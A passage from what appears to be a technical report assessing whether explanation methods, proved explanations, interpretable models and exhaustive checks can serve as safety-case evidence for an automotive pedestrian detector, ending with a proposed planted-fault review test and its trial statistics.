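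Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but its participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who always agreed with the AI would have scored perfectly. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* is more encouraging because, for some radiology reports, both the AI and the untrained readers were wrong at first, and the readers moved towards the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's prediction. The explanation may have given them the information they needed to reject the prediction.

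How a system presents its advice also affects how much people rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked facts with an AI assistant, and examines cases where the AI was less sure. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its judgement together with evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Showing two outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this overreliance.

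Showing people two candidate answers does not always help them catch an AI's mistakes, however. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but not noticeably more accurate when it was wrong. Giving people parts of the task to solve, without showing them the AI's answer, did not produce this imbalance. An operator who has to catch mistakes might therefore do better carrying out a separate check than reading an explanation.

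Relying too little on the AI can be a larger problem than relying on it too much. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities to correct an answer with the AI's help, while the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases they had right at first. Being good at answering questions did not make a team good at using the AI. The features of an explanation that made people trust it also differed from those that predicted a correct answer. This would account for much of the trouble in the other experiments, because people who look for the wrong signs cannot use explanations to tell right advice from wrong.

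### The defence of explanations in medicine

Critics have concluded from results like these that post-hoc explanations have little value for doctors. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes this conclusion and replies to four objections.

The critics mainly object that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a model works, and so give doctors a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues answer that people also rely on human experts whose stated reasons do not match the mental processes behind their judgements, and that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions understands something useful about the model, even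 if the explanation leaves out most of the computation.

This is a good answer to the claim that an approximation must be useless. It is less reassuring about any particular explanation, because scientists rely on a simplified model when its predictions have been tested. The comparison with human experts is weak for a similar reason, because a doctor can ask a colleague further questions and knows from experience how often the colleague is right.

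Critics also object that an explanation may show which parts of the input affected a model's output without showing why, and that knowing the reason for an output doesn't justify believing it. Hatherley and colleagues largely accept this. To help doctors justify decisions, they propose combining explanations with information about the model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, and about the company that built it. But most of the justification would then come from the other information, which a hospital could provide without an explainer.

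The third objection is that explanations do not teach people when to rely on a model. In one experiment that the critics cite, people reported about as much trust when given explanations without real content as when given genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues respond with a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone, and were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. A safety case needs this kind of result, and it refutes the claim that explanations never help. But it does not overturn the result of Jabbour and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues do not discuss, so a developer still has to find out which of the two results a new system will resemble.

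Hatherley and colleagues also concede that explanations do not reliably show when a model relies on spurious correlations. Their defence therefore applies to doctors looking for ordinary errors in a mostly sound model, but not to cases where the model has a systematic bias, where Jabbour and colleagues found the greatest harm.

Finally, critics warn that explanations can make doctors defer to the machine even more, and in some studies explanations have made the decisions of doctors and AI together worse. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations carry the same risk and that designers can reduce it. A system could show several recommendations, ask doctors for their own judgement before showing the AI's, or make them wait 30 seconds. These remedies are plausible for a doctor reading a scan, but they all take time, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds.

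## Proved explanations, readable models and exhaustive checks

Most explainers estimate what a network does, and there is no agreed way to check their estimates. Developers can instead compute explanations that come with a mathematical proof, or replace the network with a model that people can read. If a system has few enough possible inputs, they can also check every one without explaining the network.

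### What a proved explanation guarantees

A proved explanation, also called a formal or abductive explanation, is a set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. As long as these features keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the others vary within a stated range. In symbols, a set $E$ explains the prediction $y(x)$ if

$$y(x') = y(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in E \text{ and } |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j \notin E$$

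where $x'$ is an altered input and $\varepsilon$ is the range. The set of all features always qualifies, so researchers look for a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any feature leaves it.

Consider a toy detector that fires if it finds a head, or if it finds a torso and legs together. All three are visible in the image, and the range allows each to be visible or hidden. There are eight possible sets to check:

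| Features that keep their values | Inputs to check | Does the detector always fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | No, it fails with everything hidden |
| Head | 4 | **Yes** |
| Torso | 4 | No, it fails with head and legs hidden |
| Legs | 4 | No, it fails with head and torso hidden |
| Head and torso | 2 | Yes |
| Head and legs | 2 | Yes |
| Torso and legs | 2 | **Yes** |
| All three | 1 | Yes |

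The guarantee holds for five sets, but only the two in bold are minimal. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input to a neural network can also have several proved explanations. An engineer who sees only the explanation "head" should therefore not conclude that the torso and legs are irrelevant.

### Why the search is slow

Pixel brightness varies almost continuously, so a program cannot list every altered image. Instead, it uses a verifier, which tries either to prove that no input in the range changes the prediction or to find one that does.

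The verifier first computes lower and upper limits for the output of each unit, layer by layer. If the predicted class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case, the proof is complete. Often the limits are too loose to show this, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the verifier can treat these two cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million cases, and one with 100 has up to about $10^{30}$. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid progress in practice.

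To find an explanation, a program has to call the verifier many times. The simplest method starts with all features fixed and releases them one by one, keeping a feature fixed if releasing it would break the guarantee. For the toy detector, releasing the head first gives the explanation "torso and legs", while releasing the legs and then the torso gives "head".

The order affects the size of explanations for real networks too. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explained a small network's classifications of traffic signs. The average explanation contained 737 pixels with one published order and 352 with another, though both orders gave the same guarantee.

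Testing features separately and then releasing them together is not safe. The toy detector still fires if only the head or only the torso disappears, but it can fail if both do. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up worst cases. Suppose the predicted class leads its closest rival by 0.5, and each of three pixels can reduce that lead by at most 0.2. The program can release any two at once, but not all three, because together they might reduce the lead by 0.6. The researchers, some of whom work at Airbus, used this method to produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. The method is cautious, so it may keep pixels that do not matter.

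### What current tools can handle

FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, tests pixels in batches and switches to single pixels when batches stop helping. It also reuses work from earlier calls to the verifier. On small networks it was up to 16 times as fast as the best earlier search strategy, but on larger ones only about twice as fast at most. The table shows its results for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1:

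| ReLU units in the network | Range | Images tested | Average pixels in the explanation (of 784) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 s |
| Up to about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 min |
| Up to about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 min |

The largest network has about 17 million parameters, more than twice as many as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. But its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and the result is based on three images. Its explanations also cover more than half of each image, so they tell an engineer little.

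Many of those 457 pixels may not matter. For 249 of them, the verifier reached its 60-second limit without an answer, so they may be in the explanation only because it ran out of time. FaVeX reports these pixels as unknown and separates them from the other 207 or so, for which it found an altered image that changes the prediction. Under the older definition, which adds every undecided pixel to the explanation, the search took four hours per image and the verifier found no such altered image. The guarantee for the whole set holds under both definitions.

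Other tools have similar difficulties. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier program, VeriX, failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 units per layer. The paper's own method produces logical formulas of up to hundreds of megabytes per explanation, which nobody could read. The search takes even longer on camera images. A 640 by 480 image has 307,200 pixels, so checking them one by one would take about three and a half days, even at one second per pixel.

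Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, save time by proving less. The user of their method, ViTaX, names one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the speed limit's score. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of this ranking that can all vary without the speed limit's score overtaking the stop sign's. The other pixels stay fixed, so this guarantee is the reverse of the one defined above.

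The search needs about ten calls to the verifier for a 784-pixel image. ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 700 and 1,536 seconds for VeriX. ViTaX is still too slow to use in a moving car, but it would be practical during development.

ViTaX's lists contained 121 pixels on average for digits and 31 for traffic signs. Wang and colleagues count a short list as an advantage because it shows where the model is vulnerable. But a short list gives a weaker safety guarantee than a long one, because a proof about 31 pixels does not cover images in which another pixel also changes. The proof also does not rule out the network mistaking the stop sign for a third sign.

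ViTaX needed less than 70 seconds per image for networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, but it used a different verifier. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite for that verifier, describes guarantees that hold with high probability for inputs drawn from an assumed distribution. A safety case should not present these results as proofs covering every input in the range.

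### What the proof does not cover

A proved explanation is faithful in one precise sense, which is that the features it names are sufficient to keep the prediction the same however the other features change within a stated range. Statistical measures of sufficiency test only some of those changes. But the proof does not show that the prediction is right or that the features are a sensible basis for it. If a detector mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian, a verifier can prove that the cone's reflective stripes are enough to guarantee the mistake, but an engineer still has to recognise that stripes are a bad reason to predict a pedestrian.

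The choice of range can also hide a fault. The faulty detector works normally until a feature $v$, which indicates that the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, rises above 0.5. With $v = 0$ and a range of 0.25, the verifier correctly proves that $v$ cannot affect the prediction, so the explanation leaves $v$ out. With a range of 1, the verifier could find the fault, even though none of the test images contains a bicycle.

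Developers can choose the wider range for a single feature, but a bicycle's presence in a photograph changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. A range that allows these changes also allows the pixels to turn into random noise, so the program would have to keep most of the image fixed to guarantee anything.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, instead of black boxes that they explain afterward. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes the central reason as a gap between the explanation and the model. An unusual input may look harmless in the explanation while the model does something disastrous with it. A readable model has no such gap, because people inspect the model itself.

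Wei and colleagues turn this argument into a measurement, the maximum deviation:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the new model and $f_0$ is a reference model that experts already consider safe, such as an established medical risk score. $D$ measures how far their outputs differ, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely. The result is the largest disagreement between the two models and the input that causes it. Wei and colleagues use the worst case instead of the average because harmful outputs often come from situations that the data did not cover.

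The calculation is easy for some readable models. A decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. A program can therefore compare a tree of 20 leaves with a reference tree of 8 by checking at most 160 pairs of leaves, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. An additive model computes a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so a program can find the extreme values one feature at a time. With 25 features of ten possible values each, it looks up 250 contributions instead of trying $10^{25}$ combinations.

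In one test, Wei and colleagues compared an additive model of people's income with a decision tree. The search led them to a strange dip in the additive model's curve for capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an error that the model learned from the data. Developers hope explainers will find this kind of fault, but Wei and colleagues found it without one.

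A large deviation from the reference model does not always mean the new model is wrong. In a mortgage example, an additive model favoured some heavily indebted applicants because they had asked for preapproval, while the reference tree gave them a low chance of approval. An expert might prefer the tree's prediction. The additive model may be better for another group, where it gave lower chances to applicants with low incomes and large loans, while the tree gave everyone the same 65 percent chance.

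The method depends on structure that a program can exploit, which a model can have without being readable. Wei and colleagues also obtained useful limits for random forests, which combine too many trees for a person to follow. They leave tailored methods for neural networks to future work. Existing verifiers examine one model at a time, usually in a small region around an input, whereas finding the maximum deviation requires comparing two models over all conceivable inputs.

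A post-hoc explanation does not close this gap. Suppose a simpler model $\hat f$ serves as an explanation of the network $f$. For many ways of measuring the difference,

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f, f_0) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f, \hat f) + \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(\hat f, f_0)$$

The last term is easy to compute if $\hat f$ is a small tree. The term before it is the largest error the explanation makes anywhere. Wei and colleagues know of no post-hoc method that guarantees a limit on this error, so an explanation that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong for an input that matters.

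### Accuracy and the camera problem

A readable model can be less accurate, which itself reduces safety. In the ventilator study, the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression and a decision tree. A more flexible readable model might have lost less accuracy, since those are two of the simplest. In the mortgage example, logistic regression was no more accurate than an eight-leaf tree, so Wei and colleagues focused on additive models as a possible improvement. Developers should therefore try several readable models on their own data before concluding that they need a network.

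This advice works best when each input already means something, such as blood pressure or income. A single pixel means almost nothing, because a dark one may belong to a coat, a tyre or the road, and a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture. An additive model with one curve per pixel, or a tree that splits on individual pixels, would therefore have little useful information. Calculating the maximum deviation also requires a safe reference model. Wei and colleagues concede that general rules for driving are hard to write, though a simple rule such as "stop or turn" may be enough when there is an obstacle ahead. That rule still assumes that something has detected the obstacle.

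Some researchers try to make the image network itself more readable. Prototype-based networks compare an image with stored examples and present the closest ones as the reason for a decision. But according to *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), the examples shown are usually not enough to guarantee the decision, so they can mislead.

For a system like SMIRK, Rudin's advice applies best after the perception stage, because finding the pedestrian in the image still takes a neural network. SMIRK's sanity checks are already hand-written rules that an engineer can read.

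### Checking every input

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes a way to use a neural network safely without understanding it. It applies the method to ACAS X, a future system that tells pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Engineers precompute the best advice for each combination of positions and movements and store it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB. A small network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, but it makes mistakes.

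A Safety Net corrects them as follows:

1. The developers train the network on the entire table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct advice.
4. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and looks for a stored correction. If there is none, it uses the network.

The researchers tested this on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents:

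| System | Situations checked | Network correct | Stored corrections | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 810,000 | 222.8 MiB |

The network can be trained and tested on the same data here because the goal is to memorise the table, and there are no new cases. This is normally a serious error, since a network can memorise the answers and then fail on cases it has not seen. A less accurate network needs more stored corrections, but together the network and corrections give the same advice as the table in every situation on the list.

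This safety argument needs no explanation of the network. Once the developers have tested every input and corrected every error, it no longer matters whether the network relied on a sensible feature or a spurious one.

The guarantee has limits even in aviation. HCAS divides the full circle of directions into steps that average nine degrees, so the other aircraft will usually be between two entries. The proof covers the advice for the nearest entry but not the safety of rounding to it. An earlier version of the method used verifiers to cover whole regions between entries, but only for a restricted part of the system. Any mistake in the original table also remains. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that without such simplifications, each part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations instead of 53,792.

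There are far too many possible images to check exhaustively. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{784}$ versions, or about $10^{236}$. Developers also have no table of correct answers for images. In collision avoidance, engineers can calculate the best advice from a few measured quantities, but nobody can calculate from raw pixels whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

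SMIRK's developers might list scenes instead of images. The earlier example has 9.8 million combinations of conditions, only about a quarter of the number of situations in VCAS, and the simulator provides the pedestrian's position in each one. The developers could learn a great deal about the detector's weaknesses by running it on all of them, but they could not use the stored corrections on the road. To look up a correction, the car would first have to identify the scene, including whether it contained a pedestrian, and it needs the detector for that.

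## How the quality of explanations could be tested

Nobody can check every possible camera image, and proofs about pixels cover only a small range around each image. If SMIRK's developers want to use heat maps as evidence in a safety case, they have to test them. The test has to be reliable, so that repeating it gives about the same result, and valid, so that it measures the property the safety claim is about. A program can count the coloured pixels in a heat map with perfect reliability, but the count is not a valid measure of whether the detector relies on legs. The test also needs a pass mark, and the developers need a reason to think that explanations above it are good enough.

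### How researchers evaluate explanations now

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them supported the method only with a few examples that looked right. Of all the papers, 58 percent evaluated their explanations quantitatively and 22 percent included a study with users. Domain experts took part in only 23 percent of those user studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers. The review lists twelve properties that a good explanation might have, such as correctness and compactness, but most papers that measured any of them measured only one or two.

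*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, 11 percent included a user study, and 11 percent formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. The percentages are rough because a language model did the counting, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked.

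Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found user studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7 percent. But they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human feedback", so they would have missed studies that the abstract described in other words. The true share is probably well above 0.7 percent, though they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7 percent.

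Faithfulness tests have become common, but researchers mostly use them to show that a new explainer scores higher than older ones. That comparison can be made without a pass mark, but a certifier needs one because even the best of six explainers may be too poor to rely on.

People who use explainers at work have the same difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44 percent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. About half had chosen their explainer because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29 percent cited rigorous research behind it. Three quarters still found explanations at least moderately helpful. This is believable for people looking for faults in their own models, because they can check what they find.

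### From automatic scores to real tasks

Researchers often sort evaluations into three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, which Nauta and colleagues describe. The examples here apply them to the pedestrian detector:

| Level | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded (no people) | A program blurs the highlighted region and measures how far the detector's confidence falls | The heat map matches the detector in one defined sense |
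| Human-grounded (simple task, usually lay people) | Students use heat maps to predict what a simplified detector will do | People can learn something about a model from such maps |
| Application-grounded (real task, intended users) | Safety engineers use heat maps to decide which detectors to reject | The heat maps improve the decision that the safety case depends on |

The automatic scores take little effort to compute and are easy to repeat, but they are only proxies for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most suitable once user studies have shown that people can understand this kind of explanation, but most researchers start with the scores and never run user studies.

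Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether a better proxy score helps people at all. Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. Random ups and downs of similar size made this stretch hard to find by eye, so participants needed the heat map that marked it. Each group got heat maps with a different degree of correctness, measured by how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more without it:

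| Correctness of the heat maps | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People who used heat maps that were 70 percent correct did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The difference between the groups with 100 and 85 percent correct heat maps could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show exactly where a pass mark should be. Even in the group whose heat maps were fully correct, and so had a perfect proxy score, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern that separated the classes.

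The task was artificial and involved no real model, so nobody should copy a threshold from it into a safety case. But it does show that developers cannot pick a pass mark such as 0.7 just because it looks high. They need evidence from a task like the one their reviewers will do.

Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't test whether it is correct. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess concepts with an automated assistant, and they argue that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A study that compares an explanation with none will therefore nearly always favour the explanation. A better control group gets explanations that look the same but contain no information about the model.

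Presentation can also distort the results. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best heat maps for photographs of well-known animals. In a pilot, the three explainers' different graphic styles confused participants, so the student who ran the project redrew all the maps in one style. The final survey also hid the explainers' names. Any test with human reviewers should take the same precautions, although this survey measured only which maps people preferred, not whether they matched the network.

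### Data with known causes

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows what the correct explanation of a large network would be. Researchers can get around this by making artificial data in which they control which features determine the correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that "ground truth" can mean either these features or the features that the model uses.

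SMIRK's simulator provides exact labels for the pedestrian's pixels, but checking whether a heat map highlights those pixels is not a reliable test of its faithfulness. If a detector relies on shadows, a faithful heat map would highlight the shadows and score badly. High accuracy on artificial data makes it more likely that the model uses the intended features, but does not prove it.

Small decision trees avoid this problem because anyone can see which features they use, but an explainer that works on a tree may fail on a network with 7.5 million parameters. As a compromise, developers can plant a fault in a real network. Most of the network remains unexplained, but they know one thing it relies on because they planted it, and they can confirm this by changing the input.

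*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AXE, which needs neither an ideal explanation for comparison nor a test of how the model reacts to changes in important inputs. The researchers used it to detect "fairwashing", in which an explanation makes an unfair model look fair. A certifier has a similar worry when a company seeking approval submits heat maps, which could make an unsafe model look safe.

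### Testing the measures themselves

Software toolkits have made it easy to compute measures of explanation quality. Quantus offers a library of these measures, and OpenXAI helps users compare explainers. The categories include faithfulness, stability, simplicity, and whether an explanation highlights the right object. A shared toolkit helps teams calculate a measure in the same way, but the developers still have to decide whether the result supports their claim.

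*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, by Tomsett and colleagues, borrows a method from psychological testing to check whether a measure is reliable. It treats each image as an examiner who ranks several explainers from best to worst. If the measure is reliable, the examiners should mostly agree. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha expresses their agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the explainers were ranked at random for each image. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

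Tomsett and colleagues tried this on one image network, using 10,000 test photographs, four explainers and a program that draws the edges in each photograph without using the network. The highest alpha for any measure was 0.48, or only 0.37 without the edge-drawing program.

Tomsett and colleagues also found that two measures meant to test faithfulness ranked the explainers in opposite orders. One deletes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest first and gives a better score the faster the network's confidence falls. The other deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first and gives a better score the slower the confidence falls. The edge-drawing program scored best on the second measure, but a valid measure of faithfulness could not give the best score to a map that has nothing to do with the network. The results come from a single network, so they don't show that these measures always fail,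 and the researchers advise people to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a program that tests measures of explanation quality in two ways. A good measure should hardly change after tiny changes to the image or the network that don't affect the prediction, but should change a lot after drastic random ones. On ImageNet photographs, ten measures got combined scores between 0.48 and 0.70, where 1 is ideal. Faithfulness correlation scored lowest.

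Scores that measure whether a heat map highlights the right object often did not change when Hedström and colleagues disrupted the image. They suspect that the object was often so large that almost any heat map would overlap it. SMIRK would probably have the same problem with pedestrians close to the camera, who fill much of the picture and are the most urgent to detect.

These checks can rule out a measure but cannot show that it is valid, because, as Hedström and colleagues concede, that would require knowing the correct explanations.

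### Whether correctness needs a definition first

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field has worked in the wrong order. Researchers invent an explainer and show that it produces sensible pictures, without ever defining what a correct explanation would be. The paper proposes that they first find out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and then design a method. They would then prove what they can about the method and test the rest on data with known answers.

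Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the answer but helps the model use another feature. Suppose a camera measures the brightness of a coat, and haze lowers the reading. Let $y$ be the true brightness, $x_2$ the effect of the haze, and $x_1 = y - x_2$ the reading. A model that has to find $y$ should add the two inputs:

$$x_1 + x_2 = (y - x_2) + x_2 = y$$

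The haze contains no information about the coat, but the model can't correct the reading without it. Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME all give $x_2$ part of the credit. A heat map may therefore highlight the sky if the detector uses it to estimate the haze. An engineer who accepts legs but not sky as a relevant feature would then reject a detector that works correctly.

Deletion tests do not solve this. The model gets worse without $x_2$, so an explanation that highlights $x_2$ passes the test. That explanation is faithful, but it doesn't tell the engineer whether the detector uses the sky as evidence of a pedestrian or only to correct for haze. Haufe and colleagues conclude that engineers also need to know how the features in the data relate to each other. They also don't trust people to judge the explanations, because people may reject a correct one if it involves a pattern they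 have never noticed.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) judge an explanation by how much it improves somebody's decisions. In their view, faithfulness or stability matters only if it contributes to that improvement. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations brought no significant improvement overall.

Their method first calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information:

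$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$R_X$ is the average payoff of somebody who makes perfect use of the input $X$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the payoff of somebody who knows only how common each outcome is. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. In one example, the decision was whether to do a biopsy, based on hospital records and chest X-rays. The estimated possible gain was about 25 percent, so there was room for an explanation to help. An experiment then has to show how much of that gain people achieve with the explanation.

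Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the prediction gives the ideal decision-maker no new information, because that person could already have worked out everything relevant from those two. An explanation could still help a certifier, who needs to know whether the detector is faulty, because a heat map might contain information about the detector that is in neither the image nor the predicted box.

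The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Haufe and colleagues accept that different uses need different definitions of correctness, and Shanklin and colleagues also base the choice of measure on the explanation's use. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) combines both demands in a definition that few heat maps would meet: an explanation is "provably correct" information that measurably helps a particular audience understand something for a stated goal.

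Researchers still disagree about whether explanations can be usefully tested before a formal definition exists. It is possible to test whether explanations help reviewers find faults, because a reviewer's verdict on whether a detector has a planted fault can be checked without defining the perfect heat map. But Haufe and colleagues are right that a successful test does not explain why the heat maps worked, so it gives little reason to expect them to work on a different kind of fault.

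### A planted-fault test for the pedestrian detector

SMIRK's developers could estimate how often faulty detectors produce reassuring heat maps by planting known faults, as in the experiments with hospital tags, and counting how many their own reviewers catch with SMIRK's explainer.

They should base the faults on the two hazards in SMIRK's hazard analysis:

| Hazard | Planted fault | How to plant it |
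|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The detector needs to see a shadow | Add people without shadows to the training images and leave them unlabelled |
| Missed pedestrian | It ignores people in reflective work clothes | Remove the labels from these people |
| Missed pedestrian | It ignores bodies at the edge of the picture | Remove the labels from these bodies |
| Braking for a "ghost" | It takes striped traffic cones for people | Label cones as pedestrians |

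For each faulty detector, the developers also train a sound one. They then confirm that the faults are real by running every detector on images with and without the trigger, such as the shadow. All the detectors should do equally well on the ordinary test images, since a fault that lowers the test score can be found without an explainer. The developers should also plant some weak faults, for example by removing only half of the labels, because a detector that ignores every cone or every work jacket may be unrealistically easy to catch.

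These faults are all in the object detector, so the anomaly detector needs its own explanations and its own test.

The reviewers should be engineers like those who will do the real review, and they should have the same number of heat maps and the same amount of time as in that review. Each reviewer gets the heat maps for one detector and decides whether to accept it. Neither the reviewers nor the person who hands out the material knows which faults the developers planted or how many of the detectors are faulty. All heat maps have the same graphic style. A control group reviews the same images with heat maps from a different, randomly chosen detector. If this group catches as many faults as the other reviewers, the reviewers are getting their information from something other than the heat maps.

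The developers have to count both misses, where the reviewer accepts a faulty detector, and false alarms, where the reviewer rejects a sound one. They also have to decide in advance how to treat correct verdicts reached for the wrong reason. If a reviewer rejects a detector because it supposedly relies on trees, when its real fault is that it ignores work clothes, the rejection protects the public but doesn't help anyone repair the detector.

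### How many trials it takes

The calculation is the same as for clean heat maps. If reviewers miss 5 percent of faulty detectors, the chance that they catch all of them in 59 independent trials is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent. So if the reviewers catch all 59, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent, they need 299 trials without a miss.

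This is a demanding test even for a good explainer. If the true miss rate is 2 percent, the chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss is only 30 percent. The developers can allow for a few misses if they run more trials:

| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Trials to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see one miss and then continue to 93, they give themselves two chances to pass, and their confidence falls below 95 percent.

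The trials also have to be independent. Each needs a separately trained detector, so 59 heat maps from the same faulty detector count as only one trial. Ideally, each trial also has a new reviewer, because someone who has already found two detectors that rely on shadows will start looking for shadows. With 59 faulty and 59 sound detectors and 20 minutes per review, the reviews would take about 39 hours, not counting the control group.

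If the developers spread the 59 faulty detectors over four types of fault, each type gets only about 15. Catching all 15 shows that the miss rate for that type is below about 18 percent. To claim a miss rate below 5 percent for every type, they need 59 faulty detectors of each type, or 236 in total.

The pass mark should depend on what share of accepted detectors the safety case allows to be faulty. Suppose one in ten detectors that pass the ordinary tests has a fault of a planted type, and reviewers wrongly reject 20 percent of sound detectors. If reviewers miss 5 percent of the faulty detectors, about 0.7 percent of those they accept are faulty. If they miss only 1 percent, about 0.14 percent are. A safety case that allows 1 percent of accepted detectors to be faulty could justify the 5 percent pass mark and 59 trials, while one that allows only 0.2 percent would need the stricter 1 percent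 mark. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and developers would have to defend their own estimate.

### The faults that nobody planted

The statistics apply only to faults like the planted ones. The 59 detectors contain a sample of the faults that the developers thought of and knew how to build, whereas real faults come from whatever happened to be in the training data. If the developers don't think to plant a fault involving bicycles, no number of trials will show whether reviewers can recognise a detector that misses people pushing bicycles.

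A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the share of real faults that resemble a planted type, and $m$ the miss rate for those. In the worst case, reviewers miss all the others, so the overall miss rate could be as high as

$$q\,m + (1 - q)$$

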